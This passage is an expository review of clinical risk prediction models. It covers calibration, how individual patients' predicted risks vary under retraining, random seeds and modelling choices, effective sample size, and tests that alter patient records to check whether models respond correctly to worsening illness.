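Correcting for chance is simple if the analyst squares the gaps. Chance adds an average of p(1 − p) ÷ n to each group's squared gap, where n is the number of patients in the group, and the analyst can estimate this amount and subtract it. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes using separate data instead. For a yes/no outcome, the analyst uses some of the patients to judge whether the model's risks are too high or too low at each level, then measures the average gap in that direction in the other patients. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the chance differences in the second group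 cancel out on average. If the first step gets a direction wrong, the estimate can only fall. The estimate can therefore be falsely reassuring, which may be a worse mistake for a model that guides treatment than the false alarms the ordinary ECE tends to raise in small samples.

### What the simulated data assume

A simulation's results depend on how it generates patients. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used unrelated predictors of equal strength and a logistic formula for the outcome, so logistic regression had the right form. Carriero and colleagues generated patients with and without the outcome from two different distributions, which made the true relationship curved. In their balanced scenario, support vector machines ranked patients best.

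Carriero and colleagues repeated the experiment with records from 34,098 intensive care patients in Boston. This time the random forest trained on oversampled data, which had been the exception, overestimated risk like the other balanced models. They could not explain the difference.

Sample-size calculations also depend on assumptions about the patients. Snell and colleagues repeated their thrombosis calculation for a population in which 13% of patients had the condition instead of 22%, and the number of patients needed rose from 2,430 to 3,156. A team that used the original figure for a study in the new population could therefore recruit too few patients.

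The simulations of model training also drew their test patients from the same artificial population as their training patients. A hospital that adopts a model built elsewhere rarely has patients from the same population the model was trained on, so the model's calibration there may be worse than expected from any of these simulations.

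## Retraining experiments and the stability of one patient's risk

A developer can retrain a model to see how much one patient's predicted risk changes, even though predictions for real patients cannot be compared with their true risks. If one version of the model gives the woman with pneumonia a 12% risk and another that performs just as well overall gives her 35%, her doctor has little reason to trust either figure.

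### Four levels of stability

Riley and Collins distinguish four levels of stability to retraining: the average predicted risk, the distribution of predicted risks, the average risk in a subgroup, and the risk of one individual. They illustrated these with the simulation of 1,000 models described earlier. Half of the simulated people had the outcome, one attribute determined each person's true risk, and ten others were noise. They fitted each model using the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks the coefficients and drops some attributes, and applied all the models to the same 100,000 new people.

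| Level | Result when each model had 100 development patients |
|---|---|
| Average | 95% of the models had an average predicted risk between about 42% and 58% |
| Distribution | Calibration curves differed substantially between models |
| Subgroup with low values of the real attribute | The average predicted risk was mostly between 10% and 30% |
| One person with a true risk of about 50% | Predicted risks ran from 14% to 85% |

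A standard formula gives a minimum of 385 development patients for this model. At that size the calibration curves were much more stable, but individual risks still varied widely. Even with 5,000 patients, predictions for a person with a true risk of 50% could be about 10 percentage points off. The formula is meant to make the estimate of average risk precise and to limit overfitting, so meeting its minimum does not ensure stable predictions for individuals.

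### The bootstrap check

A developer with only one dataset cannot draw 1,000 new samples from the population. Riley and Collins recommend bootstrapping instead:

1. Use the finished model to predict the risk of every patient in the development data.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size from those patients.
3. Repeat the whole model-building process on that sample, including the selection of attributes and the choice of settings such as tree depth.
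4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times, and ideally more (1,000, for example).
6. Store each patient's original prediction alongside all the bootstrap predictions.
7. Summarise and plot the differences.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. If a developer uses the data to choose eight of 30 attributes and then keeps those eight in every bootstrap model, the check won't measure the instability that comes from choosing them.

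Suppose the original model gave the woman with pneumonia a risk of 12%, and five bootstrap models give her 8%, 10%, 13%, 16% and 21%. The basic measure of instability is

instability = average over bootstrap models of |bootstrap prediction − original prediction|

For her this is (4 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 9) ÷ 5 = 4 percentage points. Riley and Collins called the average of this figure over all patients the instability index in a preprint and the mean absolute prediction error in the published paper.

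A prediction instability plot has the original predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the bootstrap predictions on the vertical axis. The woman, whose original predicted risk was 12%, appears as a column of five dots ranging from 8% to 21%. A calibration instability plot overlays the calibration curves of all the bootstrap models, each tested on the original patients. If the curves spread widely, the finished model may well be miscalibrated in new patients, even if its own curve in the development data lies on the diagonal.

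Riley and Collins also calculate a classification instability index, the proportion of bootstrap models that put a patient on the other side of the decision threshold from the original model. At a threshold of 10%, the woman would not get a nurse's visit under one of the five models, so her index is 20%.

### Results in heart-attack patients

Riley and Collins tried the check on data from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Of its 40,830 patients, 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. The researchers built models from seven attributes, including age, sex and low blood pressure, using either all the patients or a random subset.

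| Model | Patients (deaths) | Average instability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40,830 (2,851) | 0.27 |
| Logistic regression | 300 (21) | 3 |
| Logistic regression with 20 noise attributes added | 752 (53) | 3.8 |
| Lasso with 20 noise attributes added | 752 (53) | 2.9 |
| Lasso | 752 (53) | 1.9 |
| Random forest, default settings | 752 (53) | 4.7 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 752 (53) | 1.9 |
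| Random forest, shallow trees, then recalibration | 752 (53) | 4.5 |

An average difference of 3 percentage points is large when the average risk is 7%, and some patients' predictions varied far more. With a sample of 300 patients, the bootstrap models gave predictions from 10% to 80% for someone whose original predicted risk was 50%. The sample of 752 met the recommended minimum for seven attributes, but a patient with a 40% risk from the lasso still had a 95% range of about 20% to 60%.

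The last two rows show that trying to improve calibration can make individual risks less stable. To recalibrate the forest, the researchers set aside 300 of the 752 patients, leaving 452 for training. The average instability more than doubled, mainly because the training set was smaller, but also because 300 patients were too few to estimate the recalibration precisely.

The AUROC is a poor indicator of how stable a patient's predicted risk is. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) fitted a lasso model with eight attributes to all the GUSTO-I patients and to a random 500 of them. The small-sample model had the higher AUROC on its own development data, 0.82 against 0.80. Across bootstrap versions of that model, the AUROC mostly stayed between 0.77 and 0.82, but a patient with an original predicted risk of 20% could get anything from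 about 0% to 80%. With the full dataset, the range was 15% to 25%. The AUROC averages over every pair of patients, so it can stay almost unchanged when individual predictions change a lot.

### Random seeds

Retraining a model can change a patient's predicted risk even if the training data stay the same. A neural network starts with random weights and usually learns from small random batches of patients, a method called stochastic gradient descent. A different random seed can therefore produce a different network.

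Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated the effect of the random seed from that of new training data. They trained each type of model 100 times on different samples, then 100 times on one fixed sample with different seeds, and tested every version on the same 10,000 people. They did this with training sets of 500 and 5,000.

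They used two measures. The empirical prediction interval width is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of one patient's predicted risks. The empirical decision flip rate is the proportion of all pairs of models that place the patient on opposite sides of the threshold. The five bootstrap models for the woman with pneumonia form ten pairs. The model that gave her 8% places her on the opposite side from the other four, so her flip rate is four in ten, or 40%. With many models, the highest possible rate is about 50%, when half of them place the patient on each side.

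These are the average interval widths, in percentage points, for simulated people with true risks between 40% and 50%:

| Model | New data, 500 | New seed, 500 | New data, 5,000 | New seed, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic fitting | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, stochastic gradient descent | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
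| Neural network, two hidden layers | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

With 5,000 training patients, all of these models were about 74% accurate, so accuracy did not reveal the differences. With 500 training patients, the neural networks' intervals from new seeds were only 28% as wide as those from new data, and with 5,000 they were 54% to 60% as wide. A larger training set reduced both kinds of instability, but it reduced the effect of new data faster. Miller and Blume conclude that, for neural networks, changing the seed alone causes instability "comparable in magnitude" to changing the training data, which is a loose description of these results.

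The closest match was in logistic regression with stochastic gradient descent, at 10.5 points against 11.4. A logistic regression of this kind has a single best solution, and deterministic fitting finds it every time. With stochastic gradient descent, the result presumably varies with the seed because the fitting stops at slightly different places near that solution. A developer can eliminate this variation by changing the fitting method, but it is harder to eliminate in a neural network. The comparison between model types also favours logistic regression, because Miller and Blume used a logistic model to generate the outcomes.

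A decision can be stable even when the interval is wide. The decision threshold in the simulation was about 53%. When the two-layer network was trained on new samples of 500, the intervals for people with true risks between 20% and 30% were 41 points wide, but only 2% of pairs of models disagreed about the decision. For people closer to the threshold, with true risks between 40% and 50%, 40% of pairs disagreed.

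Miller and Blume found the same pattern in GUSTO-I, where 7% of patients died and the decision threshold was also about 7%. The neural networks' predictions varied much more than those of logistic regression, both with new seeds and with new data. They varied most among patients with high predicted risks, so much of the variation was too far above the threshold to change a decision. The paper shows the GUSTO-I interval widths and flip rates only in graphs, and the exact figures it gives are for simulated people.

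A smaller test in heart-transplant patients found that seeds affected calibration somewhat more than discrimination. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) describes a method for converting complex models into scoring charts. The researchers repeated the conversion with three seeds, keeping the original models fixed. With every seed, they reached the same conclusion about whether each of the 20 charts performed acceptably. But one chart derived from a neural network had between 19 and 26 terms, depending on the seed.

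### Errors that all the retrained models share

Bootstrapping shows how much predictions vary between samples from the same data source, so it cannot reveal an error that every sample contains. If a hospital's records include deaths on its wards but not deaths at home, any model trained on them will underestimate the risk of dying within 30 days, and so will every bootstrap version of it. With enough patients, the versions will agree closely and the instability plots will show little variation.

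Riley and Collins avoid calling the range of a patient's bootstrap predictions a confidence interval, because that name would suggest that the patient's true risk probably lies inside it. They also note that the bootstrap check covers only the population the development data came from, and works poorly if those data are unrepresentative.

Bootstrapping also doesn't test the developer's choices, because it repeats the same procedure every time. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much these choices matter for predicting whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They combined 33 ways of building a model, six ways of defining measurements or handling missing values, and training data from three hospitals (in Leuven, Rome and Malmö). They ran each of the resulting 594 procedures on 100 samples, which produced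 59,400 models. Every model then predicted the risks of the same 100 real patients from Leuven. To study large training sets, they generated artificial patients that resembled the real ones.

| Training patients | Average 95% range, one procedure | Average 95% range, all procedures | Models that disagree with the majority decision, one procedure | Same, all procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points | 6% | 12% |
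| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points | 1% | 11% |

The decision was whether to recommend surgery, using a risk threshold of 10%. With 10,000 training patients, a developer who resampled the data but kept to one modelling procedure would see a patient's predicted risk vary over a typical range of 4 percentage points, and might conclude that the predictions were reliable. Other reasonable choices of method, measurements or hospital would have produced a range almost ten times as wide, and collecting more patients barely narrowed that wider range.

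The average AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 throughout, but the 59,400 models varied in quality. Among those trained on 10,000 patients, AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models would have led to worse decisions than using no model. Part of the 39-point range therefore comes from models that a developer could have rejected after testing them in Leuven. But the researchers used the same six attributes for every model, and a different selection would probably have widened the range.

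### Effective sample size

A doctor may find it hard to judge what a standard error means for one patient. *Effective sample size* (2023) expresses the same information as a number of similar patients. Imagine that the doctor had no model but had followed n patients just like this one. If their true risk is p, the proportion who have the outcome would have a variance of p(1 − p) ÷ n. The effective sample size is the value of n that makes this equal to the variance of the model's prediction across development samples:

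effective sample size = p(1 − p) ÷ variance of the predicted risk

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows how small the effective sample size can be for one person. In one example, a model trained on 500 GUSTO-I patients estimated a person's risk of death at 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. That interval corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 13 percentage points, so the effective sample size is about 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 0.13² ≈ 11. The prediction for this person is therefore about as precise as the death rate among 11 similar people, even though the model was trained on 500 patients.

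The effective sample size is lowest for patients with unusual combinations of attributes, so it can reveal groups that the development data represent poorly. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues mention withholding predictions with an effective sample size below 10 as an option. The patient in the example would narrowly qualify for a prediction, even though the interval runs from fairly low to very high risk. The calculation also assumes that the model is correct, so a large effective sample size does not rule out errors that all versions of the model share.

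Developers can plan for precise individual risk estimates before they collect data. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* presents a method for choosing a development sample large enough to give sufficiently narrow uncertainty intervals for individuals. The acceptable width depends on the decision. If doctors prescribe statins at a 10-year cardiovascular risk of 10% or more, an interval from 30% to 95% may be acceptable because every value in it leads to the same prescription. An interval from 5% to 30% is narrower but may be less acceptable because it includes the threshold.

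### Importance rankings in equally good models

Models that perform equally well can also rely on different attributes. A ranking of attributes by their importance to one model may therefore be accurate for that model but inaccurate for the others.

Ning, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for machine learning models*, ranked attributes by their importance across many neural networks. They used records from 46,318 emergency patients in Singapore and 17 attributes to predict death within 30 days. They kept networks whose loss (the error that training minimises) was no more than 5% above that of the best network, then combined the SHAP importance of each attribute across them. Age, blood pressure and creatinine were the most important, while sex and race had almost no importance. The combined ranking differed only slightly from the best network's own.

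This is reassuring for the leading attributes in that dataset, but the researchers produced the networks by varying the training of one type of model. The test may therefore understate how much rankings differ between, say, a neural network and a random forest.

Retrained models can rank predictors differently and still give most patients nearly the same risk. For example, if creatinine and urea are closely correlated, one model might use creatinine and another urea, with little effect on most patients' predictions. But if a patient's predicted risk is unstable, Riley and Collins warn that a SHAP explanation of it will also be unstable, and probably misleading.

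### Averaging many models

Any one model's predictions depend partly on chance. Training many models and averaging their predictions works well against the variation caused by random seeds. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) shows that bagging, which trains models on many resamples of the data and averages them, can make any algorithm stable to the seed if its predictions are bounded, as probabilities are. Averaging m models with independent seeds divides the seed's contribution to the standard deviation by √m. For Miller and Blume's two-layer network trained on 500 patients, averaging 100 seeds would shrink the 13.7-point interval to about 1.4 points.

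Removing the seed's effect would do little about the variation that comes from the choice of training patients. If the two sources of variation are independent, the 49-point interval found with new data would still be about 47 points wide. Bagging can also reduce the effect of the training data, but not remove it. Riley, Pate and colleagues note that random forests already average over many resamples and can still be very unstable. The default forest in the GUSTO-I table averaged 100 trees and was the least stable model there. All the models in an average depend on the same limited set of patients, so if those records omit deaths at home, the averaged risk will also be too low.

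Averaging can also change the prediction. Riley, Collins and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 5% or more. The fitted logistic regression gave him a risk of 5.1%, but the average over bootstrap models was 4.7%, which would mean no biopsy. They prefer the average because it accounts for uncertainty in the model. The difference has little practical importance in this example, because a man who sets his threshold at 5% is nearly indifferent between having a biopsy and not having one when his risk is close to 5%.

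### Whether to show patients the uncertainty

Current tools differ in whether they display an interval around a patient's predicted risk. CRASH, which predicts outcomes after a head injury, estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months for one hypothetical 54-year-old, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT, another tool for head injuries, gives only a single figure.

Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, argue that clinical AI needs personalised measures of uncertainty to improve health. Riley, Collins and colleagues consulted patient groups, who generally wanted this information. One member of a group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant quoting a 70% chance of survival. This person thought that knowing how uncertain the figure was might have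 led to changes in treatment.

Opponents reply that a risk already expresses uncertainty. A 30% risk of death means that about 30 of 100 similar people will die, and nobody knows which ones. Adding a range around the 30% may confuse patients, make them anxious or reduce their trust in the doctor, without helping them choose. An international collaboration on standards for patient decision aids advises caution for such reasons. Doctors may not benefit much either. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites studies in which clinicians struggled to interpret displays of uncertainty and sometimes ignored them.

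Riley, Collins and colleagues want every model to come with a measure of uncertainty for developers, regulators and doctors. They do not recommend showing it to every patient by default, because the same interval can matter to one person and not to another. Suppose a model estimates a 0.5% risk of prostate cancer, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy whatever the exact figure, while a healthy man of 40 might want more tests because his risk could be as high as 10%.

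Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues accept that a model can improve outcomes across a population even if its risk estimates for individuals are very uncertain, and they consider that benefit reason enough to use it. They still want doctors to acknowledge the uncertainty when discussing treatment. Their results also suggest that a tool could mislead patients by displaying a bootstrap interval. The interval covers only the variation between samples, which was about 4 points in their largest training sets, while the variation across all procedures and hospitals was 39 points. A patient who saw the narrow interval might trust the prediction more than one who saw no interval.

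## Tests that alter patient records

Editing a patient's record and seeing how the predicted risk changes is a more direct test than retraining the model, which cannot expose a fault that every version shares. Edits that describe a sicker patient test whether the model responds to worsening illness, and edits with no medical meaning test whether its predictions stay stable.

### Making healthy patients sick

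Pias and colleagues tried the first kind of edit on a large scale. They trained models to predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. Most of their results come from 21,139 records in MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital, with a death rate of 13.2%. Each record contains hourly values for 17 measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure.

They looked most closely at three models. A logistic regression used summaries of each measurement, such as its average and lowest value. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of neural network, processed the data hour by hour. A channel-wise LSTM processed each measurement separately before combining them.

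The researchers built the test cases from the "seed" records of five patients who survived and whose vital signs stayed in healthy ranges. To test temperature, for example, they replaced a seed's 48 temperatures with values scattered around 33°C and left the rest of the record unchanged. They repeated this for each of the other degrees in the range found in the database. Changing one vital sign gave 7,075 cases, changing two gave 42,500, and changing several at once gave 126,950. Another 970 cases had altered scores on a coma scale.

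A method called gradient ascent produced the last 12 cases, bringing the total to 177,507. The computer finds the small change to a healthy record that would most increase the LSTM's error, which for a patient labelled as a survivor means raising the predicted risk. It makes the change, recalculates and repeats until the vital signs in the 48-hour record drift from healthy to critical.

A model recognised a case if its predicted risk reached the decision threshold of 22%.

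| Model | One vital sign changed | Several changed | Gradual decline in one | Gradual decline in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 2 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 5 of 9 | 3 of 3 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 3 |

Pias and colleagues summarise the mortality results as a failure to recognise 66% of injuries, but the models failed in different ways. The channel-wise LSTM's predicted risk hardly changed when a single measurement was altered. It averaged 5% for very rapid breathing, and between 1% and 8% for body temperatures below 34°C. The logistic regression had negative coefficients for 13 of the 17 measurements, including temperature. When the researchers raised six vital signs to critical levels together, its predicted risk fell in every case.

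The gradual-decline cases are a weaker test of the LSTM than of the other models. The method moves a record towards the LSTM's own threshold, and the LSTM's average risks for the cases it detected were only 22% or 23%. The method is also unlikely to find a vital sign that the LSTM ignores, because changing it barely affects the LSTM's error.

Other models also failed to respond to some extreme vital signs. A transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models, responded to very low and very high systolic blood pressure, but not to very slow breathing or high fever. A random forest responded to most vital signs but not to very rapid breathing. Oversampling and reweighting, the corrections for rare outcomes discussed earlier, made little difference and sometimes made the response worse.

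### Coma scores and tumour grades

The Glasgow Coma Scale adds up scores for eye opening (1 to 4), movement (1 to 6) and speech (1 to 5), and a lower total means a more serious impairment. The channel-wise LSTM gave a risk of 1% to a patient who scored 4 for eyes, 1 for movement and 5 for speech, but a risk of 58% when the movement score was 3. Both patients have a moderate injury, and the one with the better score got the far higher risk. The logistic regression did best on this test, giving a risk of at least 30% for every severe injury.

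The recalibration mentioned earlier used isotonic regression, which could not have prevented these failures because it never reverses the order of a model's scores. If a model gives a healthy record and a critical one the same score, both get the same probability after recalibration. If it ranks them in the wrong order, recalibration can at best make them equal.

Pias and colleagues also tested models of five-year survival built from SEER, a US cancer registry. For breast cancer, they used 248,751 records and built 205,414 test cases. Their neural network raised an alert when a patient's predicted chance of survival fell below 71%. To test a discrete attribute, they took 24,875 patients from the validation data and set everyone's tumour grade to 1, then to 2, 3 and 4 in turn.

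| Grade assigned | Alerts among patients who survived | Alerts among patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 57.9% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 65.8% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 63.9% |

The network raised slightly fewer alerts for grade 4 than for grade 3, although grade 4 is more aggressive. Pias and colleagues suggest that it had too few grade 4 examples, since the registry data contain 81,749 grade 3 cases and only 3,002 of grade 4. Changing the tumour's size alone never triggered an alert. When the researchers combined a very advanced tumour, many affected lymph nodes and grade 4, the network raised alerts for 90% of the survivors and 98.9% of those who died.

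### Whether the missed patients would have died

These percentages depend on labels that are mostly guesses. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the 177,507 mortality cases. The researchers inferred the other labels from normal ranges, counting a patient as a death if the altered vital signs stayed in a critical range. But a patient with one abnormal vital sign and otherwise healthy readings could survive. A 5% risk for rapid breathing alone may be too low, but no patient had this exact record, so there is no outcome to compare it with.

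The cancer data show how wrong such labels can be. Pias and colleagues labelled every case of grade 2 or above as a death within five years. In the registry, 19% of patients with grade 3 tumours and 21% of those with grade 4 died in that time. A calibrated model given only the grade would predict about an 80% chance of survival for these patients. That is above the alert threshold of 71%, so the test would mark all of its answers wrong.

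Some of the altered records described patients who could not exist. Tumour sizes ran up to 986 mm, and the number of cases in each size category suggests even spacing. If so, about four-fifths of the tumours were wider than 200 mm. Other records were implausible because intensive care staff would not leave a dangerous blood sugar level untreated for 48 hours, and few patients can talk clearly while making no movement, even in response to pain. Pias and colleagues measured the gap between the altered records and the training data using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far values would have to move for one dataset to match another. It was 33.4 for cases with several altered vital signs, compared with 12.4 for an ordinary test set.

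They reply that such conditions could occur in practice and that a model should then raise an alarm. This is reasonable for states that any doctor would recognise as lethal, but it does not make 37.7% or 66% a good estimate of how often a model would miss a dying patient on a real ward. Comparing two versions of the same patient gives stronger evidence because it needs no label: raising six vital signs to critical levels should not lower the predicted risk, whatever the true risk is.

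A model that assigns lower risk to sicker patients may still reflect its training data accurately. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023), which also used MIMIC-III, describes a risk score that rated patients with a coma score of 3 as less at risk than those with a 6. Its authors call this "a realistic reflection" of the data that contradicts medical knowledge. One possible reason is that deep sedation also lowers the coma score. The LSTM's predicted risks also dropped for the worst coma scores, perhaps for the same reason.

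### Checking only the direction

Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, avoided death labels altogether. They took 1,001 intensive-care admission notes and made 166,731 altered versions, each with a different age, gender, ethnicity or vital sign. They then asked eight large language models to predict mortality. For a vital sign, a prediction is correct if the risk moves in the same direction as the severity:

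sign(new risk − old risk) = sign(new severity − old severity)

The models differed substantially in how consistently they passed the test, and standard performance measures did not show this. The result also depends on the severity scale chosen for the test. DeVisE's scale ranks a systolic pressure of 120 to 139 as worse than one of 90 to 119, which is debatable for a patient in intensive care.

Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, found that a model that had passed the usual checks could predict a lower risk for worse disease. They used data from 435 patients in a British trial to predict whether early bladder cancer would return. For each patient, they changed one attribute to the next-worse value found in the data and recorded whether the predicted risk fell. In an XGBoost model, adding carcinoma in situ (a flat, aggressive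 form of the disease) lowered the predicted risk in 90.2% of cases. Raising the tumour's stage lowered it in 74.3%, by up to 22 percentage points. Logistic regression also got the direction wrong for carcinoma in situ, giving it a negative coefficient in all 50 training runs.

The model's AUROC was 0.718, and recalibration brought its calibration slope to 1.00 without removing the reversal. Abbas and colleagues report signed SHAP values that clearly show the problem, although they say SHAP missed it. Their claim is true only of the usual plot of the ten most important attributes, which included neither stage nor carcinoma in situ.

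However, the model had learned a real pattern. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at the lowest stage, 28.4% at the next, and 18.8% of those with only carcinoma in situ, probably because doctors treated the more dangerous cancers more intensively. For patients who will get the same treatment, the "reversed" predictions may be right. Abbas and colleagues argue that the pattern would fail in a clinic that treats patients differently, but they also report it in a second British trial, so it is not limited to one dataset.

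That defence does not work for the number of tumours. In the model's own trial data, patients with more tumours had more recurrences, as doctors expect, yet adding tumours lowered the predicted risk in 19.7% of cases. Overfitting is a plausible cause, because by a standard formula, a model with this many attributes needs 1,454 patients.

### A flat curve is perfectly smooth

A body-temperature example puts numbers on the conflict between stability and responsiveness described earlier. A common definition of smoothness, known as Lipschitz continuity, limits how quickly the risk can change:

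|risk at x − risk at x′| ≤ L × |x − x′|

A smaller L means a smoother model. Suppose a developer requires L to be at most 5 percentage points per degree. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of no more than 8% in severe hypothermia, so between 37°C and 33°C its prediction rose by an average of at most about 2 points per degree, well within the limit. An invented model whose predicted risk rises steadily from 1% at 37°C to 50% at 33°C changes by about 12 points per degree and would fail. Yet only the second model would alert a doctor to the danger. A model that didn't use temperature at all would have an L of zero for temperature, the best possible score.

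Pias and colleagues warn that training a model to have a small L could make it even less sensitive to a patient's decline. A developer can avoid this by testing small and large changes separately. A measurement error of 0.2°C would shift the invented model's risk by about 2.5 points, which few doctors would object to. The developer could therefore set a maximum change in risk for errors of that size, and also require a minimum change for a four-degree drop so that a flat model, which would meet the maximum, still fails.

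The two direction tests also differ in how they score an unchanged predicted risk. DeVisE counts it as wrong when severity has increased. Abbas and colleagues count only a fall in risk as wrong, so a model that ignores an attribute passes their test.

### Noise and equivalent records

Adding random noise to the inputs is the simplest test of stability. Selya, Anshutz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting unplanned medical visits among patients with diabetes*, used records from 43,831 patients to predict who would make an unplanned visit, such as to an emergency department. They added noise to one attribute at a time and measured the model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy in patients with and without an unplanned visit.

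| Attribute with added noise | Fall in balanced accuracy from 65.8%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol | 1.4 |
| Blood pressure | 1.3 |
| Body mass index | 1.1 |
| Tobacco use | 0.8 |
| A1C (long-term blood sugar) | 0.1 |
| LDL cholesterol | 0.0 |

The small falls matter more because the model scored only 15.8 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Noise in HDL cholesterol removed about 9% of that advantage. Selya and colleagues ran the test to find the most important attributes, and did not present it as proof of stability. A fall of zero for LDL could mean that the model handles errors well or that it hardly uses LDL. As with the similar test in TRIAGE, overall accuracy can stay nearly the same while results for individual patients change substantially.

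Noise can affect one prediction much more than another, even when both use the same sensor. *Managing Exercise-Related Glycemic Events in Type 1 Diabetes* reports tests with up to 20% noise in continuous glucose readings. The AUROC fell by less than 0.12 for seven of eight kinds of blood-sugar event, but by 0.216 for high blood sugar during exercise. *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines* describes a similar experiment with errors in yes/no attributes from a large US health database. Accuracy always fell as errors increased, whichever attribute contained them.

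A hospital can also record the same fact in a new way, for example by changing the units of a blood test or the version of its diagnosis codes. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, 2026), a framework for testing clinical AI before use, measures the proportion of patients for whom the model's decision flips when their record changes but their health does not. A model passes if the average over a set of changes is below 5%. In Bellibatlu's test on 2,000 artificial patients, an XGBoost model had an AUROC of 0.961 but failed with an average of 6.4%.

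| Change to the record | Decisions that flipped |
|---|---|
| All ages raised by 5% | 2.5% |
| All ages raised by 6% | 3.4% |
| 5% random noise | 9.8% |
| 10% random noise | 10.1% |

Whether the model passes depends on which changes the tester includes, as Bellibatlu acknowledges. It would have passed if the test had included only the age changes. None of the four changes is a true change of encoding. Raising all ages by 5%, for example, makes a 70-year-old patient 73.5, and a responsive model should give the older patient a somewhat different risk. Bellibatlu suggests that future tests use real changes of units and codes.

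A weak model can pass this test. In data from 99,492 hospital stays of patients with diabetes, a model of early readmission had an AUROC of only 0.636, but noise flipped just 0.04% of its decisions, probably because hardly any patient had a predicted risk near the threshold. If that threshold was 50%, as in the rest of the framework, the same noise could flip many more decisions at a hospital that used 10%.

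### Shifted thresholds

RISED also includes a test that changes the decision threshold instead of the patient record. The threshold starts at 50% and is varied from 10% to 90%. A model fails if any of these changes would alter the decision for more than 10% of patients. For the artificial patients, moving the threshold to 10% changed 19.9% of decisions, while moving it to 45% or 55% changed only about 2%. In the readmission data, the largest change was 49.1% of decisions.

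This test has little to do with a model's safety. The proportion of decisions that change is the proportion of patients whose risks lie between the two thresholds. The decisions ought to differ, because a threshold of 10% reflects a very different view of harms and benefits from one of 50%. All four datasets failed, and so did all three types of model that Bellibatlu compared on the artificial patients. A model can pass by giving nearly everyone a risk below 10% or above 90%, which would reward overconfidence. The results for 45% and 55% are more useful because they show how many patients a small disagreement about the threshold would affect.

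### Missing measurements

Hospitals differ in how often staff take measurements, and a model may rely on those habits. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) compared models that used different parts of the same intensive-care records. One used recent values and their trends, and another also used the timing and frequency of measurements, which can be informative because worried staff may check a patient more often.

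Pike trained both models, one using trends alone and one also using timing, on 7,762 patients from Boston. It tested them on 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals, then deleted parts of the test records. Log loss, the average logarithmic score, was about 0.29 for both models on complete records (lower is better). Deleting the last 12 hours gave a higher log loss than deleting the same number of measurements at random. The extra loss was 0.007 for the model with trends alone and 0.032 for the model that also used timing.

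When Pike trained the models on the other hospitals' own data, timing improved predictions slightly for complete records but made them worse when only a quarter of the measurements remained. Retraining on similarly thinned records made timing useful again. But the retrained timing model had a log loss 0.018 higher on complete records, so a hospital would have to know which kind of record to expect. Recalibration restored the benefit of timing when half the measurements remained, but not when the last 12 hours were missing.

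Pike chose the rule for these deletions, whereas in a real hospital a measurement may be missing because the patient seemed well, a machine broke or the ward was busy. Random deletion cannot reproduce those reasons, so it tests whether a model still works with less information, but not how it would perform at a hospital with different measurement practices.

### Monotonic constraints

If a model's predicted risk moves in the wrong direction when an attribute changes, a developer can add a monotonic constraint. This requires that the predicted risk never fall as the chosen attribute gets worse, with everything else held fixed. In a model made of decision trees, the training algorithm rejects any split that would break this rule.

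Several studies found that constraints reduced accuracy little, if at all. When Abbas and colleagues constrained seven attributes in the bladder cancer model, its AUROC went from 0.718 to 0.723. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) studied 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Their unconstrained models predicted better survival at some later cancer stages than at earlier ones. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which attributes should affect predictions in a consistent direction, and built the answers into an XGBoost model without compromising its performance.

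How much a monotonicity constraint harms a model's performance depends on whether it matches the data. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) reports tests on five datasets of loan defaults and bankruptcies. Discrimination usually fell only modestly, while the effect on calibration varied more. When the researchers deliberately imposed constraints in the wrong direction, the AUROC fell by 2.5% to 21.2%.

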